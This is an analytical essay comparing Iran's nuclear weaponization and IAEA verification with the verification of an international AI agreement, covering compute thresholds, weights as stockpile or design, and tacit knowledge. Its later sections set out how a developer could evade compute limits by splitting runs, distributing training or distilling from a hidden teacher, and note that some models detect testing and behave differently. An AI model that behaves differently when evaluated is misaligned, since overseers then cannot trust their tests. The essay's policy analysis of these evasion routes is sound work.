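Enrichment plants are relatively easy to monitor because inspectors can measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. Designing a weapon, testing explosives and running simulations can involve little or no nuclear material, so inspectors may have nothing to measure.

Weaponization sites can also be much smaller than the enrichment plant at Natanz, with its thousands of centrifuges. *Steps to Weaponization* (2025), from FDD, an American think tank that opposed the JCPOA, says Iran would need only small, ordinary-looking facilities for the initial assembly work. The IAEA never determined whether Iran had built a plant for assembling weapons in series. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* says some American and Israeli media reported that Israel's October 2024 attack on Iran destroyed a building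 at the Parchin military complex where scientists might have been doing secret weapons research.

Even if inspectors find the right building, they may not be able to tell what it is for, because some of the equipment has civilian uses. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) points out that oil exploration laboratories use explosive systems of a type that also matters for weapons. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, says that computer modelling is even harder to identify because a cover story can easily disguise it.

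Timing the work is at least as hard as finding it. Analysts can turn a number of centrifuges into a number of months because enrichment has a unit, the SWU, but weapon design has no equivalent. A state can work for a few years, stop, keep the drawings and finished parts, and start again later. An inspector who discovers a workshop may not know whether the project is beginning or nearly over. FDD reports that Iran's own managers considered the main weaponization project 40% complete in 2002, but that figure is a share of a plan and is hard to convert into time.

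Other countries have their best chance of noticing weaponization by tracking the uranium. FDD argues that Iran would have to move its enriched uranium out of monitored storage and that this would alert the IAEA. But Iran could wait until perhaps two months before the bomb was ready, when most of the weaponization would be finished. According to the Arms Control Association, a full test explosion would be very hard to hide, but a state that carries one out already has a working device.

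### How evidence of Iran's past work emerged

Iran ran an organised weapons programme, the Amad Plan, from the late 1990s until 2003. In a 2011 report, the IAEA included an annex on the programme that drew partly on intelligence from member states and described signs of work on most stages of weaponization. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the findings covered attempts to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal and shape it into components, the development of a detonator, and studies of how to fit a warhead to Iran's Shahab missile.

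Closing the investigation took even longer. Iran and the IAEA agreed in 2007 on a plan for settling the open questions, and the agency issued its "final assessment" in December 2015, according to Kerr. Meanwhile, some of the work had continued on a smaller scale. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a covert effort to fill technical gaps and preserve what Iran's scientists had learned under the Amad Plan. The IAEA concluded that computer modelling continued until 2009. In 2018 Israeli agents seized Iran's secret nuclear archive, which contained extensive records of the programme, including a weapon design.

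These dates somewhat exaggerate the detection delay, because intelligence agencies usually know things before they become public. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* credits American intelligence with identifying both Iran's illicit activities and its decision to stop them. Still, the judgement that Iran had stopped in 2003 dates from 2007. Even a delay of one or two years would be longer than the JCPOA's target breakout time. The Iranian case also suggests that documents and informants are more likely than routine inspections to expose weaponization work.

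### Section T and whether inspectors could verify it

The JCPOA restricted weaponization in Section T of *Annex I*, which banned four kinds of activity that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device: simulating such devices on computers, and work on certain detonation systems, on specialised cameras used to study explosions, and on explosively driven neutron sources. The Joint Commission, the body of participants that oversaw the deal, could approve the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring, but could not approve the simulations or neutron sources (UN Security Council, 2016). Unlike the limits on enrichment, Section T had no end date.

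Banning specific tools and activities also made violations easier to prove. If Iran used a listed technology without permission, it broke the deal, and nobody had to show that it intended to build a bomb. The Brookings author, who had confronted foreign governments over Iranian nuclear work, called this distinction "incredibly useful".

Section T was weak on verification. Other sections required Iran to declare its activities or give inspectors access, but Section T did not mention the IAEA. Russia concluded that the agency had no authority over the section, while Western governments and the agency disagreed, according to Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters in September 2017, "Our tools are limited." Two days after that interview, Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, complained that Iranian officials were also refusing to allow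 inspections at military sites, in a statement that Iran Watch published as *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017).

Blanc thought the criticism was misguided. He argued that the deal and the Security Council's resolution gave the IAEA the job of verifying all of Iran's nuclear commitments, including Section T. The agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95% of the work using the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. The cases the protocol could not cover were still hypothetical.

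According to Blanc, the agency's technical managers also wanted Iran to declare, as a baseline, any past work or equipment that Section T now banned. Blanc expected any such declaration to be incomplete and misleading. The managers also wanted the deal's participants to agree on detailed technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc objected that a precise list could in effect permit Iran to work just below the thresholds.

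Blanc seems right about the legal authority, but in practice, without a declaration, inspectors had no list of equipment to check and no reason to visit one laboratory before another. Brookings, which also defended the deal, accepted that inspections would follow only after someone found evidence of illicit work. Section T therefore relied on intelligence agencies to detect violations and on the IAEA to confirm them. The Institute for Science and International Security later said Iran had likely violated the ban on computer modelling after 2016. Computer modelling is probably the hardest item on Section T's list for an inspector to confirm.

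### Up to 24 days for access

If the IAEA suspected banned work at a site that Iran had not declared, it had to follow a procedure in Section Q of the same annex:

1. The agency tells Iran the basis for its concerns and asks for an explanation. There is no deadline for this step.
2. If the explanation does not resolve the concerns, the agency can request access, giving its reasons in writing. Iran can propose another way to settle the matter.
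3. If the two sides have not reached a satisfactory arrangement within 14 days of the request, the Joint Commission takes up the dispute. It has 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by the votes of at least five of its eight members.
4. Iran then has 3 days to carry out the solution.

The 24 days run from the request for access, so they do not include the time spent on the agency's initial questions. Under the voting rule, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran could still refuse to comply, but this would trigger the deal's dispute process and eventually the return of sanctions. In the worst case, inspectors would wait much longer than 24 days or never get in.

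How much the delay matters depends on what Iran is hiding. Uranium tends to leave tiny particles that are hard to clean up completely, so inspectors who arrive three weeks late may still find traces. But staff could remove computers, cameras and paperwork in a day, so the procedure was better suited to finding a secret enrichment plant than the activities in Section T.

The 24 days also became a bigger problem as breakout time fell. They are about 7% of a one-year breakout time, but more than three times the one-week breakout time of 2022.

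### Published estimates of weapon-building time

Estimates of how long Iran would need to build the weapon range from several months to about two years. The Congressional Research Service has collected the main American estimates. The Arms Control Association reports a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, and FDD based its figures on work by Olli Heinonen and David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security.

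| Who made the estimate | Date | Time | What it covers or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 2015 | About 1 year | Every step except making the material; done in parallel with enrichment |
| Israeli threat assessment | June 2020 | About 2 years | Building a bomb once Iran decides to; 6 months to make the material |
| State Department official | April 2022 | About 1 year | The fastest reasonable path, allowing for gaps in Iran's knowledge |
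| General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | March 2023 | "Several months" | An "actual nuclear weapon"; he did not explain his assumptions |
| FDD | February 2025 | 6 months | A crude device |
| FDD | February 2025 | Within 2 years | Series production of weapons that missiles can carry, using the old programme's sites and activities |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of endpoint. FDD's two figures come from the same experts and evidence, but the figure for a series of missile warheads is about four times the figure for a crude device because a crude device is much easier to build. The long Israeli estimate may also include more than a first device, though the leaked summary is unclear on this.

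Analysts also disagree about how much of the weaponization work Iran had already done. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports indicate that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and it may lack experience with uranium metal. FDD rates most of the main components as ready or likely ready. Its assessment relies heavily on the archive seized in 2018 and on judgements about what Iran has probably done since, so its six-month estimate is best read as a plausible fast case.

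The US estimates got shorter between 2022 and 2023, but it is unclear whether Iran had made progress or Milley was counting something different. Public statements from the intelligence agencies don't help much. In an annual assessment in 2024, the agencies said that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but they left this phrase out of later assessments in 2024 and 2025. FDD connects the omission to reports of possible weaponization work. The omission is weak evidence compared with the 2025 assessment's statements that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003.

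### Iran since June 2025

Iran already had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The period since then is therefore the closest nuclear parallel to an AI agreement in which a forbidden training run has already finished.

In May 2025, before the strikes, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American agencies estimated at the time that a finished bomb would take about three to six months, including that enrichment. Reuters made the second estimate public in a May 2026 report, which appears in Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. On these figures, weaponization accounted for almost all the time Iran still needed to build a bomb.

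After the strikes, the agencies raised their estimate of the time to a bomb to between nine months and a year. Reuters' sources did not say how much of the increase was for enrichment and how much for building the weapon. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, so the time needed to produce the material for a bomb must have risen sharply if Iran has no others. But a small plant could shorten it again, because each bomb's worth of material needs only about 62 SWU of further enrichment. Even 500 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do that in about seven weeks.

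A second and much longer war began on 28 February 2026, but by May the estimate had not changed, mainly because American strikes had concentrated on conventional military targets and Iran's leadership. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, also pointed out that Iran still had all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew, and that it was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The real delay may be longer than estimated, because Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Albright said that knowledge can't be bombed but "know-how certainly can be destroyed", and he thought these deaths had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

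Public discussion often confuses the two timelines. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* calls the estimate of up to a year a "breakout" timeline, although it is the time to a finished bomb. Sada Elbalad, an Egyptian news site, reported in September 2026 that President Trump said Iran had been about two weeks from having a nuclear weapon. One week of enrichment and one week of conversion would add up to two weeks, but only if Iran had secretly prepared everything else. The US intelligence agencies' estimate of three to six months implies that it had not. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *US and Israel said Iran's nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026) distinguished the two timelines, saying that Iran could have made the material for about five weapons in under a week but still had to build a warhead, mount it on a delivery system and, above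 all, decide to do so.

No newer official estimate seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service wrote in October 2026 that the current assessed timeline was "unclear". Part of the difficulty is that the IAEA has lost "continuity of knowledge", its term for an unbroken record of where the material is and in what condition. The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted. It could not locate the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. It believes that about half of the 60% stock was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check.

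Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* explains that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran responded to further requests in November by insisting that the war must end permanently before inspectors can return to the bombed sites.

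There is still no verified evidence that Iran has used this gap to move towards a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in October that he saw no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment. In March, Grossi said the agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons", as the Arms Control Association reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but construction at a known plant is easier to spot by satellite than a small workshop or a few containers of uranium in a tunnel.

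In its estimate from before the strikes, FDD assumed that moving the uranium would alert the IAEA. Without inspections, Iran might now be able to move it without anyone noticing. The estimate of nine months to a year starts when Iran begins the work, so other countries would have that long to respond only if they found out immediately, and might have no time if they found out late enough.

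## Weights compared with a stockpile of fissile material

Iran's missing 60% enriched uranium is worrying mainly because most of the enrichment work is already done. This is also the best reason to treat a trained AI model's weights as a stockpile, since anyone who has them does not need to repeat the training run.

### Stored work

Making the 48.6 kg of 60% uranium needed for one bomb takes about 6,090 SWU, starting from natural uranium. Enriching it further to 90% takes only about 62 SWU with 20% tails, so about 99% of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium reaches 60%.

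*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a figure of about 3×10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the main training run. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be less than 3×10²² FLOP.

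Running the model takes far less compute than training it. A common rule of thumb is two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7×10¹³ FLOP, or roughly one forty-billionth of the compute used in the training run.

| | Uranium for one weapon | DeepSeek-V3 |
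|---|---|---|
| Work already stored | About 6,090 SWU, in 48.6 kg of 60% uranium | About 3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Work to finish or adapt it | About 62 SWU | Typically less than 3×10²² FLOP |
| The second row as a share of the first | About 1% | Typically less than 1% |
| One use | Uses up the material | About 7×10¹³ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, with the weights unchanged |

The similar percentages are partly a coincidence. Uranium enriched to 3.67% would still need more than a third of the total enrichment work, and some kinds of post-training take much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. The MIRI draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training, about 3% of the computation in DeepSeek-V3's training run. Still, in both cases one long and expensive process accounts for most of the effort, and the rest can be quick.

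The time needed to reach weapons-grade uranium depends on the equipment as well as on the amount of work left. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025), a teaching paper from Yale's physics department, counts separation stages instead of separative work units (SWU). By that count, 20% uranium is only about halfway to weapons-grade. But the second half involves about 25 times less material, so in an idealised case a plant that took a year to make a tonne of 20% uranium could rearrange its machines and produce about 200 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly two weeks. Fine-tuning a trained AI model can be similarly fast. If a group of chips took 60 days to train the model, the same chips could fine-tune it with 1% of the computation in about 14 hours.

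SWU measures the separation a plant has achieved, while FLOP measures the effort that went into training, so it is closer to a measure of the electricity a plant uses. A developer can waste computation on bad data or inefficient methods, while another gets the same result with less. An inspector can also measure the enrichment of a uranium sample directly, but can't tell from a file of weights how long the model was trained, only how many parameters it has.

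### Big facilities first, small ones later

Another strong likeness is that the expensive step tends to need a large building and a lot of equipment. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, illustrates this with a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus next to the nuclear power plant that supplies it. He calls both "detectable and monitorable". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for handling advanced AI as a national security problem, expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily.

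The agreement's limit determines whether a forbidden training run would need a campus like that. According to the MIRI draft, 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 160 of them could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten weeks, using a few hundred kilowatts, thousands of times less than the Amazon campus. The rate is close to the chip's rated maximum, so a real run might need two or three times as many chips, but they would still fit in an ordinary server room. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 80,000 chips 20 weeks and would be much harder to hide.

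A strict limit therefore covers more models but loses much of the visibility that makes training resemble enrichment. The MIRI draft addresses this by tracking fairly small groups of chips. It would require licensing or monitoring above 16 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements.

A violator could also spread the training out. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, of BLOOM, a model whose training took 5.8×10²³ FLOP. In theory, a developer could have hidden that run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, although it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

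Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and many of the techniques for tracking nuclear material would not work on them. Power use can reveal that a building contains a lot of computing equipment, but Ansari notes that inspectors cannot tell from power use alone whether the equipment is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation. Chips are easier to monitor in one respect, because so few companies can make them. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, whereas Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls. Inspectors could probably count chips leaving the factory more easily than they could find diverted ones.

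The work that remains after the main training run may not be visible. At the MIRI draft's rate, 16 H100s, which would fill two standard servers, could fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 with 3×10²² FLOP in about three weeks. Even the few hundred old centrifuges that could finish enriching a bomb's worth of Iran's 60% uranium would take up more space.

### What counts as the fissile material

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about what corresponds to fissile material. The appendix by Sastry and colleagues alone contains two versions. Its main diagram puts chips in the place of yellowcake. A factory turns raw materials into chips, which a developer uses to train a model, much as a mine and mill produce yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into enriched uranium. A footnote corrects this by comparing chips with centrifuges, because chips do the processing and data is the material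 they process.

The footnote's version, which compares chips to centrifuges, is better because a training run leaves the chips intact and ready for another run. The feed material is then data, which is much easier to obtain and share than uranium. The JCPOA limited both Iran's centrifuges and the uranium it could put into them. An agreement on AI could limit chips fairly directly but would have trouble limiting data.

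Existing models may be a closer match for the uranium stockpile. A developer can continue training one instead of starting from scratch, just as Iran could start from 3.67% uranium instead of natural uranium. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant for these older models. It resembles a cap on enrichment level because it restricts how much further anyone can train them.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead aim to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they compare making the chips, not training the models, to enrichment. They also compare the amount of computing power, which largely determines what an AI system can do, to the amount of fissile material, which influences a bomb's yield. In a separate chapter on information security, they compare weights and research ideas to secret weapons research and design details.

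This disagreement arises partly because the two works address different problems. Sastry and colleagues focus largely on how governments can see and influence large-scale AI development, so the training run is central. The nonproliferation chapters of *Superintelligence Strategy* are about keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Such groups are more likely to steal or download a model than to train one, which makes chips the scarce input.

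Sastry and colleagues see "no obvious parallels" between released weights and the nuclear case, because someone with moderate expertise could use the weights without the large computing resources needed for training, whereas information about nuclear weapons has often not been enough to build one. This contrast somewhat understates how much weights resemble fissile material, since a thief with enough highly enriched uranium could also skip the most demanding industrial step. However, releasing weights makes them available to everyone at once, and this has never happened with fissile material.

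### The missing significant quantity

Calculating breakout time requires a defined endpoint, which for uranium is the IAEA's significant quantity. AI has no agreed equivalent. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above a compute limit, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a limit.

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, whereas critics of the IAEA's significant quantity wanted to cut it by a factor of about eight. Existing laws do not establish where a ban should start either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but this triggers safety duties rather than a ban. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call the choice of level the key question. At the time, they thought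 the EU's threshold probably covered several existing models and the American one probably covered none. In January 2025, the US government revoked the order that contained its threshold.

The uranium figure has at least some basis in physics, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, which scientists can calculate for a given material and design. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train models and their scores on standard tests, so training computation is a good guide to general ability. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how much harm the model might cause. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) goes further and argues that computation thresholds replace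 a contested question, which uses of AI amount to weaponization, with the easier question of what officials can count.

Other measures also have problems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that the number of parameters rises with training computation but is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and model designs and algorithms are hard to quantify.

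Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that testing a model's abilities can replace physical inspection. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but a test of an AI model can only show that it has an ability, not that it lacks one. Some recent models can also detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, a problem inspectors don't face when they measure uranium.

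Countries could still choose a threshold. The significant quantity is partly a convention, and 10²⁴ FLOP could serve as a legal line in the same way. Negotiators could then estimate how long a country would need to cross it. But they would have much less reason than with the significant quantity to think that a model just over the line was dangerous or that one just under it was safe.

Limits on AI weights would also need different counting rules from limits on fissile material. Two lots of weapons-grade uranium, each half a significant quantity, are together enough for one bomb, but two models that each took half the permitted computation do not combine into one model at the limit. However, a developer can train a single model in several stages, so an agreement would have to count the total computation behind each model, including any earlier model it was built from.

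### How a stock of weights changes with time

A state that tests its only bomb has used up its material, but a model's weights are still there after someone runs it. The holder can test the model, correct its faults and try again, paying only for the chips and electricity. The first forbidden model is therefore probably more useful to its owner than the first bomb's worth of uranium.

Weapons-grade uranium will be as useful in ten years as it is now, because U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Stored weights do not decay either, but a model falls behind as other developers find better methods. Sastry and colleagues expect that only a few rich developers will have a capability at first, and that it will gradually spread to others with less computing power. Limits on computation may therefore do more to delay access to a capability than to prevent it.

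Any computation threshold weakens as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. The MIRI draft sets its limit low partly to allow for this. One of the treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have the member states meet at least once a year to review their threshold.

A forbidden model loses its lead over other models but keeps its abilities, so others cannot simply wait for it to become harmless. If it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen this year, it could still do so next year. It may even become more capable without further training, through newer ways of running a model, such as letting it reason for longer before answering. A successful agreement would also preserve a cheater's advantage for longer, by slowing down the competitors who would otherwise have overtaken the cheater.

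A capable model can also help build its successor by writing code, producing training data and running experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for the point at which AI systems take over AI research. A stockpile of enriched uranium doesn't improve the centrifuges, although it can fuel a reactor that produces plutonium, another bomb material. A state with 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges enriches at about the same rate in the tenth month as in the first, while a developer with a forbidden model might be working faster by then. If so, the developer would make more progress in each month that other countries spend judging the evidence than in the month before.

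Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, could make a violation harder to detect. Ansari describes a scenario in which a company trains a "teacher" above the legal threshold, never releases it, and uses it to produce a "student" below the threshold. Inspectors who checked only the student's own training would find nothing illegal. A rule that also counted the teacher's computation would put the student over the threshold, but inspectors could apply it only if they knew the teacher existed. Training and running more ambitious successor models would still require many chips, so finding and shutting down those chips would slow both.

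### The general dispute over nuclear analogies

Some critics think that differences like these make the comparison unhelpful. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept one important similarity, that both technologies need finite physical inputs that relatively few countries control, but they find the differences more significant. Companies lead AI development (they produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced two), the cost is falling, and software spreads easily. They would prefer rules on how countries use AI, modelled on the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks.

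The critics also argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civilian and military use, whereas the same AI system might help one person develop a drug and another make a nerve agent. Iran's case suggests that the nuclear line is less sharp than they claim, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They still have a point, because enrichment to 90% is a strong sign of military interest, while no amount of training computation is comparably suspicious, since a larger model is also more useful for ordinary business.

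Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found the same objections in much of this literature, along with others, such as the speed of AI progress and the lack of the kind of agreement about risks that followed Hiroshima. She replies that an analogy can be useful without being a close match. Researchers can use concepts from nuclear strategy to describe a rivalry, including the ways in which AI differs, and can treat the strategy's failures as warnings. The bold proposals of the 1940s also make similarly ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss, and it is useful to know when a nuclear policy would clearly not work for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes a similar position on proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, describing the analogy's usefulness as "functional and institutional, not literal".

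Hatz is persuasive about the uses she describes, but breakout time requires a closer analogy than most of them. A concept such as deterrence can still apply when the analogy is loose, but an estimate in months depends on the quantities that go into it. During a training run, chips and FLOP can stand in for centrifuges and SWU, as long as countries agree on a limit. After the run, the computation stored in the weights shows only that the most expensive step is finished, not how long the holder needs to turn the weights into something dangerous.

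## Weights compared with a weapon design

The main alternative to comparing finished weights to a stock of fissile material is comparing them to a weapon design. Weights and designs are both information, so a thief can take a copy while the owner keeps the original. Sastry and colleagues call trained models "non-rivalrous" for this reason, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Both are also useless without physical resources: fissile material for a bomb design and inference compute for weights.

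On this view, a violator that has just finished a forbidden training run is like a state with a good bomb design but no fissile material. How reassuring that is depends on how little a bomb design is worth on its own and whether chips are nearly as hard to get as fissile material.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a bomb using only public information. Officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard designing one would be for such a state. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, recounts the project from the surviving records.

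A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. Livermore expected the project to take a year. It took about three years of part-time work, which amounted to about three person-years. In April 1967 the design had its "hypothetical test", an assessment on paper, since nobody built the device. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, later told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

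The same project estimated that the plants needed to produce 50 kg of plutonium, about six significant quantities, would cost around $60 million in the money of the time. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Three person-years of design work is tiny by comparison, and plutonium production was "the major expense", according to the project's cost appendix. A country that stole a finished design would therefore have saved only a small part of the effort.

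Several facts weaken this as evidence about design work in general. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quartile of new American PhDs in physics. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. The project stopped at a paper design, so nobody found out how hard the parts would have been to make. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that lacking someone else's design would not delay a capable state for long.

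Stolen AI weights let a thief skip training, the most expensive step, whereas a thief with a weapon design still has to obtain the fissile material. So although weights and designs are both information, weights are worth more to a thief relative to the work that is left.

### The designs that the Khan network sold

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya and, according to Western governments, to Iran and North Korea. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, describes them as a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a missile warhead that China had tested in 1966. In his account, Khan used the design to entice customers to buy his more expensive product, the centrifuges. Khan,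 at least, seems to have thought that the equipment for making bomb material was worth more than the plans for a bomb.

Libya did nothing with the plans. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), a report to the agency's board, Libya said it had not even tried to find out whether the documents were credible or useful. Inspectors then visited Libyan workshops, universities and military research institutes. They concluded, in the 2008 report of the same title, that Libya lacked the capabilities to design or manufacture weapon components, and they found no sign that it had tried. Libya had not produced any enriched uranium either. It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, but the parts that arrived included none of the rotating ones.

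Libya had a similar experience with centrifuge plans. It received some design documents and components in 1991 but did not successfully test a single machine until 2000, three years after the network sent it 20 assembled ones. A UN embargo explains part of the delay, but Libya still got much further with assembled machines than with drawings.

The same warhead design was far more useful to Pakistan. Albright says Pakistan got it from China in the early 1980s and developed smaller, lighter warheads from it. Pakistan had a large weapons programme of its own, with engineers who could use the plans and plants that could make the material. A design seems to be almost useless to a state that lacks most of the other things it needs to build a weapon.

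Some of the network's designs were computer files. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted data from the Tinners, a Swiss family who worked with Khan. Albright reports that it included designs for weapons smaller and more advanced than the one in Libya. The Swiss government decided in November 2007 to destroy the files, and the IAEA supervised their destruction. But Crail writes in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that investigators had reportedly also found the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. It is unclear from these accounts whether Iran or North Korea received a copy.

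An IAEA official told The Independent that "the genie is out of the bottle", and that the blueprint, although incomplete, would be very useful to anyone with a weapons project. The official also said that building a bomb would be very complicated for a terrorist group, and other experts agreed that it takes a state's infrastructure. The loss of the files was serious mainly because some of Khan's possible customers had enrichment programmes. Governments could still watch for centrifuges and uranium, even though they could not recover every copy of the design.

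### Tacit knowledge

The plans were useless to Libya only partly because it could not enrich uranium. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and therefore stored and copied in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, such as an experienced machinist's feel for when a part is right, has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be, so a file cannot hold it.

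MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapon designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would disappear with them, and nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A later generation could still read the documents, but would partly have to reinvent the bomb in order to build it.

In the Nth Country Experiment, three newcomers produced a credible weapon design from published sources. This is not a clear counterexample, because they did not have to make the weapon, and making it takes most of the hands-on skill. Frank thought that stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, while "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult." *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists other things a state needs, including chemists, specialists in materials and electronics,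 processing plants, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Dennis calls the list incomplete.

Someone who stole a bomb design would still need the material and the skill to build the bomb. If weights were like a design, someone who stole them would face the same two obstacles.

### What weights can do that a design cannot

Lack of skill is much less of an obstacle with weights than with a bomb design, which people still have to turn into a bomb. Once an operator has loaded the weights onto suitable chips, the software immediately produces answers, computer code or actions at about the standard the original developer achieved. Sastry and colleagues think that someone with moderate expertise in machine learning could do this.

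Weights also do not fit neatly into MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. A language model that writes good code has something like a programmer's skill. This skill resembles tacit knowledge because nobody has put it into words and engineers cannot read it off from the numbers, yet it sits in a file that anyone can copy. The bomb-making know-how that is hardest to write down is also the hardest to steal, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights gets both kinds of know-how at once. AI models also could not be uninvented, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, just because their developers retired, since the stored weights would still run.

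Running the weights still takes some skill. An operator has to split a large model across several chips, and a thief who took only the weights might have to reconstruct parts of the developer's private software. But this is ordinary engineering that many companies do with open-weight models. A more important limit applies to physical tasks. A model's explanation of a laboratory procedure is explicit knowledge, and the reader may lack the hands-on skill to follow it, which is the same weakness Libya's blueprints had. This limit mostly disappears for work done entirely on computers, such as breaking into a network.

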